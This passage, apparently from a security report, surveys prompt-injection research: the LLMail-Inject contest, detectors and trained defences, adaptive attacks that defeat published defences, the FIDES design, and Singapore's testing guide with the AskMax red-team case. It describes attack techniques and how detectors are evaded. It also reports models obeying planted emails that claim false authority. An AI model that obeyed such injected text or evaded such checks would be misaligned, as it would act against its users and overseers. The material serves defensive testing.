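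The organisers ran every scenario with two models (Microsoft's open Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) and five defence settings, for a total of 40 combinations. Contestants could read a description of each defence but not its exact prompts. They never saw the assistant's answer, but after each attempt the website showed them which stages their email had passed. There was no penalty for failed attempts and the best teams won money, so these attackers had far more reason to persist than the pilot users of GOV.UK Chat.

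### How the defences work

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's words. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character. Encoding converts the document into a format such as Base64. In each version, the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey instructions in the marked text.

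The Microsoft team tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents containing simple instructions to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters cut the attack success rate from about 60% to about 30%, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo became much worse at its ordinary work when it had to decode the text first. The contest used delimiters and datamarking together.

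It is not entirely clear why the marks help. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a version of spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to recognise it as an instruction. If so, the model has not really learned to tell which text came from whom.

An injection classifier is a small model that reads incoming text and scores how much it resembles known attacks. The contest used Prompt Shield, a commercial classifier that Microsoft trained on private data. Such classifiers are fast and need little compute, but ordinary office emails can resemble attacks because they often contain instructions to colleagues.

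TaskTracker looks inside a model instead. It records the model's internal activations *h* before and after the model reads the emails, and takes the difference:

δ = *h*(request, emails) − *h*(request)

A simple linear classifier then uses δ to predict whether the model has taken on a new task. For example, if the user asked for a summary, the model's task should still be to summarise after it reads a newsletter. An operator who accesses a model through an API usually cannot see its activations, but can run the check on a separate open model, as the organisers did when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant.

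The judge model in this contest checked incoming emails rather than grading answers. Its prompt told it to reason about whether any of them was an attempt to manipulate the assistant, then return a verdict. In the last setting, an email had to get past all of these defences at once.

Training adds another layer. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini to rank instructions by source, so that the operator's outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in a retrieved document. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model, learned to resist injections from pairs of replies. For an input *x* that contains a planted instruction, *y*⁺ is a reply that does what the user asked and *y*⁻ is one that obeys the planted text. In the standard form of this method, training reduces

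−log σ( β log[P_new(*y*⁺ | *x*) / P_old(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log[P_new(*y*⁻ | *x*) / P_old(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and P_new, P_old and β mean the same as in the formula for training refusals. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more probable and the bad one less so, compared with the model before training. As with trained refusals, the result is a tendency, and no code enforces it.

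### What the submissions achieved

The main phase brought in about 371,000 submissions.

| Stage | Submissions | Share of those at the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 371,000 | – |
| Reached the model | 362,000 | 98% |
| Escaped detection | 180,000 | 50% |
| Made the assistant call the tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Correct address | 6,100 | 85% |
| Correct content | 3,000 | 49% |

Fewer than 1% of the submitted attacks succeeded from start to finish. Very few failed because the assistant didn't retrieve the attacker's email, but half the scenarios guaranteed that it would be retrieved, and in the others the contestants knew how the search worked.

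The detectors stopped more attacks than the table suggests. Of the 183,000 emails they flagged, 21,400 (12%) would otherwise have completed the attack, compared with 1.7% of the emails that escaped detection. Emails that control the model well are also easier to detect, so contestants had to give up some control over the model to avoid detection. Across both groups, about 24,400 emails would have worked if nothing had been blocked, and detection stopped nearly nine in ten of them. An assistant with no detectors would probably have done even worse than those figures imply, because contestants would not have needed to disguise anything.

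The overall success rate is a poor measure of the danger from one determined attacker, because some submissions only probed the defences, and teams often tried hundreds of versions against one combination before reusing a successful one on others. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated what share of the teams that tried eventually succeeded. The table gives this share for the data-theft scenario with GPT-4o-mini, alongside results from other tests of the same defences.

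| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before a team's first success | Attacks caught when replayed | Real emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–88% | 4–6% |
| Judge model | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5% |
| All together | 17% | – | 99.8% | 10% |

The averages cover all four scenarios and leave out teams that never succeeded. The last two columns are not exactly comparable, because the replay used only emails that had made the assistant call the tool, and its detection thresholds may have differed from those in the test on real emails.

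The judge model caught 99.4% of attacks, but a third of the teams still got at least one past it. With six misses in a thousand, an attacker willing to send several hundred emails can succeed. The judge also costs much more to run than a classifier. The wrongly flagged emails came from a sample of 1,000 Enron messages. If 10% of legitimate emails were flagged, the assistant would reject five of the 50 emails an employee might receive in a day, which the organisers accept is too many for a real product.

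Attacks on GPT-4o-mini were least successful when the model read only two emails, so a test on short inputs may understate the risk to an assistant that normally reads ten. When Phi-3 had to read many datamarked emails, almost no attack worked, possibly because the model could not make sense of the marked text. If so, the same failure would make the assistant useless for ordinary email.

To strengthen the defences for the second phase, the organisers updated the classifier and TaskTracker, rewrote the judge's prompt, and added a blocklist that also caught close paraphrases of earlier attacks. Contestants made 90,916 submissions, and none defeated the full set of defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. This is much stronger evidence than a few hundred casual attempts would give. However, at least three teams defeated the same defences when the assistant ran on the weaker Phi-3, and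 this phase had no retrieval step. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell which change mattered most.

The attackers had improved as well. The updated classifier caught 68% of attacks from the main phase but only 49% of those from the second phase, and the original judge's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 96.5%.

### Old attacks on newer models

After the contest, the researchers replayed its attacks on models that had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with reasoning set to high. For the GPT-5 models, the researchers passed the emails in as tool output so that the models' trained ranking of sources could take effect. The attacks succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, which was designed to resist prompt injection.

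Some of these models had looked almost immune in other tests. Attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against SecAlign on existing benchmarks, and at most 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 on tests with agents. Those benchmarks mostly repeat a few attack templates, which developers can train against. The contest's emails were written by hundreds of people, and many of the emails read like ordinary work mail.

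The most recent figures come from 500 new emails that the researchers had GPT-5.4 write, based on the types of attack that had worked in the contest. Of these, 90 (18%) succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2. These are the researchers' measurements, not OpenAI's, and they describe an attacker who doesn't revise failed emails. If each email had an independent 18% chance of success against GPT-5.4-mini, an attacker who sent five would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

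The operator's instructions to the assistant also matter a great deal. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tried 4,300 of the contest's injections on SecAlign and on the Llama model it was built from, asking each to summarise the emails and report anything suspicious. Neither model sent an unauthorised email, although SecAlign had failed a third of the time in the earlier replay. The choice of emails may explain part of the difference, but the request to report anything suspicious probably helped. Llama reported 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%, apparently because training SecAlign to ignore planted instructions had made it worse at telling the user about them.

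An injection score from a supplier therefore needs two other facts beside it: which test produced it, and how many attempts the attacker had.

### Attackers who know the defence

Contestants adapted their attacks to the defences by hand. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also adapted their attacks, but with much larger resources. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

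Three of the twelve defences add text to the prompt: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) and RPO (which uses a protective prompt optimised by a program). Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign rely on training. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters.

The remaining two use a hidden check. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret word while reading the suspect text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to the document rather than the user.

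For each defence, the team chose an adaptive attack. A program proposed hostile text, scored the result and revised the most promising versions. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks in which an agent encounters planted instructions. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the adaptive search, which could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

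| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
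| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. The adaptive search succeeded against the model in three of four scenarios, so a developer who ran only the fixed attack would have reported a perfect score and missed the vulnerability.

The other defences did no better. SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Attacks succeeded up to 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had claimed that it missed almost nothing, but the researchers always got past it. Two of the filters also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed, so an operator would lose much of the assistant's usefulness for fairly little protection.

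Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so these rates are only a partial measure of a product's safety. Against the filters, their program could also see the detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing an assistant could not. Still, where the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence.

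In the human contest, as in LLMail-Inject, single attempts rarely worked but persistent attackers still got through. Only 0.2–1.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or PromptGuard. Yet at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the humans and the search program attacked, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

The two studies seem to disagree about combining defences. Nasr and colleagues say that stacking more filters did not stop their attacks, while no attack in the second phase of LLMail-Inject beat the full set of defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. But the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested did not include TaskTracker or the contest's judge model, the two strongest detectors in LLMail-Inject. It is still unknown whether the full LLMail-Inject set would survive a well-funded adaptive search.

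### Can better training and detection be enough?

The argument for continuing to improve models and detectors is that they make successful attacks rarer. The contest's emails succeeded against GPT-5 less than half as often as against GPT-4o, and the combined detectors stopped most of the teams that faced them. Nasr and colleagues, who are critical of filters, still consider them useful against careless or opportunistic attackers, and the hostile text that security companies have so far found on public web pages is mostly crude.

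Detectors may also improve by using context as well as the suspect text, because a sentence about deleting files is normal in a computer manual but alarming in a news story. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to read the user's question together with the retrieved passage. The model caught 99.4% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless passages, while PromptGuard caught 90% and wrongly flagged 69%.

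Those results come from a single author, and the same pipeline generated the training and test examples. No attacker adapted to the detector. When Rai tried the detector on texts from PoisonedRAG, which contain false claims but no instructions, it caught almost none.

The case against relying on detection is that an attacker who finds a rare failure can use it repeatedly. Someone who discovers a payment description that gets past a bank's filter can send it to every customer. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that trained resistance and filters give only probabilistic protection, and that banks and hospitals need rules that ordinary code enforces every time.

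Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and argue that no fixed rule can stop every attack without also blocking legitimate requests. Suppose an email asks the assistant to process a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should do so only if the claim is true, but an attacker's email can be identical to a genuine one, so any rule that blocks the attack also blocks the real refund.

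They also tested how current defences handle such claims. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply or merely said that an automatic reply would be fine. Two versions of PromptGuard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is a harsh test, because the classifiers are designed to detect a different kind of attack and are not given the user's request. Without that request, they cannot determine whether a reply is appropriate, because that depends on what the user wants, which the email does not show.

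Training did not help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign replied to 88% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54% for the Llama model it was built from. Both models also replied to many of the neutral emails, so they often went beyond the user's request even without any deception. In a separate test of an email assistant, a program that kept rewriting false context succeeded 96.7% of the time, while fixed attacks succeeded less than 1%.

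The argument is informal, and it applies to an assistant that must decide from the text it is given. A well-designed system could also check the department head's approval in the expenses system, where a stranger cannot write, or ask the user. Both options have drawbacks. Costa and colleagues warn, for example, that people who have to approve many actions grow tired and start clicking yes. Still, even if no rule for reading emails can be perfect, a system could firmly limit the actions an email can trigger.

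### FIDES: limiting what an obeyed instruction can do

FIDES, the Microsoft research design that came up in the discussion of the bunq attack, sets such a limit with its labels for trust and permitted readers. When the system that Costa and colleagues designed combines two pieces of information, *x* and *y*, the result inherits the stricter label:

- trusted(*x*, *y*) = trusted(*x*) and trusted(*y*)
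- readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to their manager.

1. The planning model reads the request, which counts as trusted, and asks for the three emails.
2. Ordinary code fetches them and labels them untrusted, because outsiders can write to the mailbox. It stores them in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
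3. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever the variable contains. This model might obey an instruction in one of the emails, but it can only write text. The code stores that text in another untrusted variable.
4. The planning model, which has still not read a word from the emails, asks to send the new variable to the manager.
5. Before anything leaves, code checks the labels. The decision to send and the choice of recipient must rest on trusted information, though the message itself need not. If the message contains confidential material, the manager must be among its permitted readers.

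An instruction to send the summary to a stranger would fail because it never reaches the model that chooses the recipient. The attack in LLMail-Inject would fail for the same reason.

When a plan depends on what an email contains, the planning model can send a question to the second model and restrict the form of the reply, for example to yes or no. An attacker may still be able to change a no to a yes, but a one-bit reply cannot contain a new instruction. The operator decides which actions may depend on such an answer.

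With suitable rules in force, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Practical attacks still worked when Costa and colleagues switched the rules off. Without the rules, the extra machinery made FIDES 6.3% less useful than a basic agent. With the rules in force, FIDES completed more tasks than a basic agent, 8% more with GPT-4o as the model and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. This is because a basic agent reads untrusted text directly, after which the rules let it do very little, while FIDES keeps that text from the planner and can continue with the task.

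CaMeL, another design from 2025, also keeps untrusted text away from planning. Nasr and colleagues left this kind of design out of their tests because in most of their scenarios the plan never depends on the planted text, so the attack was bound to fail. Five of them had helped create CaMeL, so they were not neutral, but their reason follows from how it works. They concede that such designs suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. For example, an assistant can't plan how to "do everything on my to-do list" without reading the list. And an assistant that never acts on what an email says will ignore the department head's real approval as well as the forged one.

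These designs also leave some kinds of output unprotected. FIDES treats a reply to the user as harmless by default and checks its rules only before the assistant uses a tool. In the example, a planted instruction could still make the second model write a false summary, which the manager would receive even though every label was correct.

Adding a check on the answer would not solve this for a RAG assistant. Almost everything such an assistant says comes from retrieved documents, so a rule against answers based on untrusted text would stop an assistant that searches the web from answering. Allowing only trusted documents would still let their mistakes through. Code can verify that a payment goes to an approved account by checking the account number against a list, but no label records whether an interest rate is correct or a paragraph is offensive.

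FIDES also assumes that the user is honest and trusts whatever they type, so it doesn't protect against someone who jailbreaks the assistant to get instructions for a crime. To keep the text of answers safe, an operator still depends on controlling what enters the corpus, checking finished answers and displaying links safely, and must attack the assistant to find out how often those measures fail.

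## How a security review tests an assistant: Singapore's guide and the AskMax test

Operators who test their own assistants by attacking them have to decide what to try, how often to try it and what result to accept. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published voluntary guidelines on these decisions, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The guidelines cover applications built on language models, including RAG assistants, and draw partly on a pilot in which over 30 companies tested real products. In one of those tests, a French firm sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to AskMax, the chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport.

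### Why jailbreaks are a separate risk

IMDA asks operators to consider five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision-making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. "Undesirable content" covers text that is socially harmful, illegal or against the operator's policies. The term is narrower than "undesirable output" because IMDA lists false answers and leaked data as separate risks.

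Vulnerability to adversarial prompts overlaps with the other risks, because an attacker usually wants a false answer, a harmful one or private data. IMDA distinguishes it by dividing a hostile prompt into an attack goal, the prohibited thing the attacker wants, and an attack technique, the way the attacker asks for it. In its example, a bank's assistant refuses a plain request for a customer's card number but answers when the attacker's technique is to claim to be the branch manager.

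This division lets a tester keep the goal constant and vary the technique. Suppose 200 plain requests for help with money laundering produce 4 prohibited answers (2%), and the same 200 requests wrapped in role-play produce 60 (30%). The assistant usually recognises the subject and refuses, but role-play can override its refusals. Reporting only the combined rate of 16% would hide this difference. If both rates were 30%, the role-play would have had no effect, and the operator would need to find out why the assistant answers plain requests.

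The boundary between undesirable content and adversarial attacks isn't always clear, because IMDA includes gradual pressure over several messages both in its tests for the former and in its list of techniques for the latter. Two testers could therefore file the same failure under different risks, and anyone adding up the totals could count it twice.

### When to test, and what counts as a pass

IMDA's main advice is to test just before release, when the guardrails and other components are in place. It recommends using both benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with criteria for marking the answers, and red teaming, in which testers adjust their attempts as they go. Benchmarks make results comparable, but they cover only attacks someone has already thought of and are poorly suited to long conversations.

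For a benchmark, IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts on a narrow topic and 100–200 on a wider one. This is enough to find common failures but not rare ones. If an assistant fails on 1% of prompts, a test of 50 independent prompts will miss the problem about 61% of the time. IMDA also estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category, but this is much too low. The number of prompts *n* has to satisfy

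0.9999ⁿ = 0.0001, which gives *n* ≈ 92,000

With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only about 63%.

Operators should set their pass mark before testing, so that a disappointing result does not tempt them to lower it. They may adjust it afterwards, but IMDA wants them to document their evidence for the change. For illegal content and high-stakes subjects such as self-harm, it recommends a pass mark of zero failures on the benchmark. An assistant that meets this mark may still fail on prompts the benchmark doesn't contain.

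Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has about 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of the answers to be safe, so an assistant could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. The reasoning is that most users are harmless and that no application can resist every creative attack. Litmus partly compensates for this allowance by requiring an investigation of even a single failure in the most serious categories.

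Where no absolute standard exists, IMDA suggests comparing the application with, for example, an earlier version or its underlying model. IMDA considers it reasonable to expect an application to be at least as safe as its model. The Bloomberg experiment is a reason to test that expectation.

### PRISM Eval's test of AskMax

AskMax answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The case study from the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up in 2023, lists it as a multi-turn chatbot with retrieval-augmented generation. One module filters the user's question, another retrieves curated airport information, a language model writes the reply, and a last module reviews the reply before the user sees it.

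Changi Airport Group worked with PRISM Eval, a testing firm in Paris. PRISM Eval's Behaviour Elicitation Tool writes a hostile prompt, has a judge model score the reply, and uses the score to improve the next prompt. The tool could test for 17 categories of behaviour, and the two organisations chose six: the spread of false information, manipulation, hatred, help with crime, exploitation, and violence.

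The prompts went to a staging copy of the chatbot, not the live service. Each of the six categories had about 4,500 prompts on average. The judge scored each reply from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (full compliance with detailed harmful information). An attack counted as successful if the reply scored 3 or more, so a partly harmful reply that scored 2 counted as a failed attack.

PRISM Eval and the airport each spent about 50 hours on the work, and the chatbot's developer needed about a week to connect the chatbot to the testing tool. PRISM Eval changed its platform during the pilot, which broke the earlier scripts, so the testers had to adapt them.

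The published findings are mostly about testing methods rather than AskMax's safety. PRISM Eval had built its tool largely for bare models, and the case study recommends adding techniques suited to a complete application with filters and query rewriting. It also notes that there is no accepted standard for deciding when a public chatbot is robust enough. The partners compared AskMax with bare models on PRISM Eval's leaderboard but acknowledged that a RAG assistant differs too much from a bare model for a simple comparison.

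The case study omits the number of successful attacks, the results for each category, and the scores from the leaderboard comparison. It also omits the judge model's error rate and any measurement of whether later improvements worked. PRISM Eval's tool reports the average number of steps it needs to produce a prohibited answer, but the case study doesn't give this figure either. An operator has a good reason to keep working attacks secret, and perhaps to delay results until it has fixed the weaknesses. But although the total of 27,000 prompts shows effort, it isn't evidence that the assistant is safe without a count of successful attacks.

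Even the average number of steps would have been hard to interpret alone. If each step had the same independent chance of success, an average of 50 steps would mean a 2% chance per step. But the tool learns from each reply, so its chance of success should change from step to step. The average also has to account for searches that never succeeded, because leaving them out makes an assistant look easier to attack than it is.

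A second firm, Guardrails AI, tested AskMax for invented facts, toxic speech and excessive refusals. It simulated about 100 conversations on each topic, using the airport's documents to make them realistic. This meant the airport could learn about wrong answers to ordinary questions as well as harmful answers to hostile ones. The case study doesn't describe any test with planted documents, so neither firm's testing is evidence of how AskMax would handle hostile text in its corpus.

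### Scope and a map of who can write

A full review of a bank's assistant would begin with a written list of prohibited outputs. Each entry should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether an answer breaks it. For example, "no steps for hiding where money came from" is better than "no harmful advice", which leaves too much to judgement. The list needs to cover harmful, off-topic, false and deceptive answers, as well as leaks of private data. The testers also need ordinary questions that the assistant must answer, so they can measure wrongful refusals.

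IMDA describes two ways to choose what to test. An operator can rate each risk on a broad list, which is easier to defend to a regulator, or ask what could really hurt the business and the people it serves, which is quicker. Risks need more testing if the users are vulnerable, the assistant connects to other systems, or nobody reviews its output. IMDA advises running a small test even for risks that seem minor.

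Next, the testers list everyone who can write text that reaches the model. For the bank, this includes the user, the staff who edit the system prompt, the people who write each document, and anyone who can send an email, upload a file, or fill in a database field that the assistant reads. A tester who considered only documents would miss the transfer description that carried the attack on bunq.

The map should record, for each writer, whether anyone checks the text, how soon it becomes searchable, and whose questions could retrieve it. A supplier's message that reaches only one employee needs different tests from a public page that could reach every customer. The map also shows indirect routes, such as an employee copying a stranger's email into the internal wiki.

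### Attacks from the question box

For each prohibited output, the testers send a plain request and then combine it with different techniques. IMDA lists ten families of techniques. Five are role-play, encoding, translation, gradual pressure and repeated examples. Two more are hiding a harmful request in a logic puzzle that requires long reasoning, and specifying an output format so that private data appears as one column in a table. The other three try to override earlier instructions, appeal to emotion, or overload the model with irrelevant text.

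Software can produce the combinations. The testing company AIDX began with 68 questions from Fourtitude, which builds customer service chatbots for businesses in Southeast Asia. AIDX used language models to turn these into 680 hostile prompts, then applied ten techniques to them. IMDA stresses that the quality of the original questions was essential. Fourtitude had written them from its experience of which topics are sensitive in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, and a general benchmark might not cover those topics.

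The tests should cover every language the assistant supports. When the security company Vulcan tested a manufacturer's internal RAG chatbot, the guardrails worked in English but failed in Chinese. Role-play was the most effective attack technique. Retrieval had increased the amount of confidential material an attack could expose.

Public test sets are a useful start but are seldom enough. Advai, a British testing firm, tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious WhatsApp messages, with 300 samples from PINT and 100 from BIPIA. PINT is a set of prompt injections and harmless messages for testing detectors, and BIPIA plants instructions in outside content. Advai then added 386 prompts that people had written for CheckMate, including doctored content and subtle imitations of scams. IMDA reports that these custom prompts were essential for finding weaknesses particular to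 the service.

Testers also need to supplement fixed prompts with adaptive attacks, since LLMail-Inject and the work of Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading a low score on fixed attacks can be. IMDA recommends red teaming for this purpose, and advises limiting testers' exposure to distressing material and supporting them.

### Attacks from planted documents

Tests that plant documents must run on a copy of the corpus, because a real customer could retrieve the hostile text from the live one. IMDA recommends identifying each source of outside text, creating a few harmless-looking documents that contain instructions, and asking ordinary questions that lead the assistant to read them. The defence succeeds if the assistant treats the instructions as information and neither discloses data nor changes what it is doing.

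The tester should insert the hostile text into the copy by the route a real attacker would use. If suppliers submit documents through a web form, the tester should use the form, because cleaning and splitting the documents may remove the instruction or separate it from the words that get it retrieved. IMDA allows testers to paste simulated text into the model's input when the full route is hard to reproduce, but Chang and colleagues' experiments on email assistants show that this shortcut can make the measured rate too high or too low.

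IMDA's procedure tests for planted instructions and treats data poisoning as a broader security risk that needs other tests. An operator who follows only this part of the guide could therefore miss the attack in PoisonedRAG. To cover it, the bank's testers should also plant documents that contain a false interest rate but no instructions, varying the number of these documents and the amount of correct text alongside them.

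To test for data leakage, IMDA suggests marking some records in the corpus as confidential and trying to get the assistant to quote them. Testers can put a unique invented phrase in each of these records. A text search for the phrases will then find verbatim leaks without a judge model, but it will miss paraphrased ones. Testers should repeat the test from accounts with different permissions, because showing a customer a record that a manager is allowed to see could be a serious leak.

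### Testing the parts and the whole

The attack success rate against the finished assistant measures how often prohibited answers reach users, but it doesn't show where the assistant is weak. Suppose 1,000 attacks reach the bank's assistant. The input guardrail blocks 900, the model refuses 80 of the other 100, and the output guardrail blocks 15 of the remaining 20. Five prohibited answers reach the user, so the attack success rate is 0.5%.

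Nearly all of that protection comes from one check, the input guardrail. If an attacker learned to get past it and the later stages performed as before, 1,000 attempts would produce about 50 prohibited answers. IMDA recommends testing components in isolation and also comparing the application with and without them. In the staging copy, the testers could switch off the input guardrail and send the same attacks again to measure the effect.

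Component tests also help an operator choose a fix. A classifier may miss an attack because it does not recognise it, or because it gives the attack a fairly high score that is still below the blocking threshold. Lowering the threshold fixes the second problem but also blocks more honest questions, while the first calls for better training data or another check. With planted documents, testers should record separately whether the retriever selected the text and whether the model followed the instructions in it, because a low overall attack success rate could depend entirely on a retriever that the operator plans to replace.

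A correct answer can also hide a retrieval fault. IMDA notes that an application may answer correctly even after its retriever has returned irrelevant documents, because the answer was in the model's training data. The same application may fail when someone asks about a fee that was not in that data.

### Checking the plan against OWASP's lists

Reviewers can use two OWASP guides to find gaps in a review plan. The *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (OWASP, 2026), published in August, ranks the risks, and the AI Testing Guide provides tests. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates the guide's first full version to November 2025 and describes four layers: application, model, data and infrastructure. OWASP's files for the guide contain 32 tests, 14 of them for the application.

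The table matches the attack stages of a review to both, using the rank order in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* and the titles of the tests.

| Stage of the review | Risks in the 2026 Top 10, with rank | Tests in the AI Testing Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Map of writers | Supply chain (4), data and model poisoning (5) | Supply chain tampering (INF-01), harmful content in data (DAT-04) |
| Direct tests | Prompt injection (1), sensitive information disclosure (2), hidden context exposure (8) | Prompt injection (APP-01), sensitive data leak (APP-03), unsafe outputs (APP-05), prompt disclosure (APP-07) |
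| Planted-document tests | Prompt injection (1), data and model poisoning (5), misinformation (7), vector and embedding weaknesses (9) | Indirect prompt injection (APP-02), embedding manipulation (APP-08), hallucinations (APP-11) |
| Components and whole | Excessive agency (3), improper output handling (10) | Agentic behaviour limits (APP-06), runtime exfiltration (DAT-02) |

Unbounded consumption, ranked sixth, concerns excessive use of computing resources and needs its own tests. Scoring, human checking, reporting and retesting apply to every stage.

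The ranking reflects practitioners' concerns rather than a count of attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried it. Misinformation, by contrast, is among the leading risks by recorded incidents but ranks only seventh.

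OWASP advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions. A reviewer can test that design by making the model in the staging copy follow a planted instruction every time, then checking what the rest of the system lets it do.

### What testing tools automate

garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, sends a model large sets of known attacks, repeats them, and runs detectors over the replies. PyRIT, from Microsoft, provides parts from which testers can build their own attacks. Some parts translate or encode a prompt, some use another model to carry on a conversation with the target, and others score the replies. IMDA's guide has a companion toolkit called Project Moonshot, which runs both benchmarks and red teaming. PRISM Eval's tool is now open source too.

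These tools automate the repetitive work of rewording prompts, sending them, and doing a first round of marking on the replies. The tester still has to establish whether the bank prohibits tax advice, or whether a supplier can write to the internal wiki. A general detector may recognise a racial slur, but it won't identify a 7% interest rate as wrong unless the tester supplies the correct one.

Testers also have to connect the tool to the complete chatbot, which is what AskMax's developer spent its week of work doing. Connecting the tool to the model provider's interface is easy, but it tests only the model by itself.

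### When the judge model is wrong

Judge models make it possible to mark thousands of answers, but rare successes magnify their errors. Suppose the bank's testers make 2,000 attempts and 12 of them truly succeed, a rate of 0.6%. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 1% of the failures. The expected results, rounded to whole runs, are:

| | Flagged by the judge | Not flagged | Total |
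|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Attack failed | 20 | 1,968 | 1,988 |
| Total | 31 | 1,969 | 2,000 |

The judge flags about 31 runs, but only about 11 of them are real successes. A report that relied on the judge alone would give a success rate of about 1.5%, more than twice the true rate. Most of the flags are wrong because the 1% error rate applies to 1,988 failures, while the 90% detection rate applies to only 12 successes. If the attacks had succeeded 20% of the time, about 96% of the flagged runs would have been real successes.

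A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result:

true rate = (share flagged − wrong-flag rate) / (catch rate − wrong-flag rate)

Before rounding, the judge flags 1.53% of the runs, so the estimate is (1.53% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 0.6%. When successes are rare, a small error in the judge's assumed false-positive rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the judge actually flagged 2% of failures but the tester assumed 1%, the corrected estimate would be about 1.7%, nearly three times the true rate.

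People should therefore check all the flagged runs, which in this example means reading 31 answers instead of 2,000. They also need to look for successes the judge missed. A random sample of 200 unflagged runs would probably contain none, because only about one of the 1,969 is a success. Testing the judge on a separate set of answers that people have already marked, including many real successes, is more informative. Even then the estimate is rough. If the judge catches 45 of 50 known successes, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

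IMDA recommends that people review samples of the judge model's decisions, especially on subjects where human markers may disagree. It warns that judge models can give different verdicts on the same answer and may rate longer answers more highly. It also favours simple scales, because people apply complicated ones inconsistently. In the AskMax tests, Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of adjustment before its judge models' verdicts matched the criteria it had agreed with the airport.

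### Repeated attempts and prompts that always work

At a success rate of 0.6%, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

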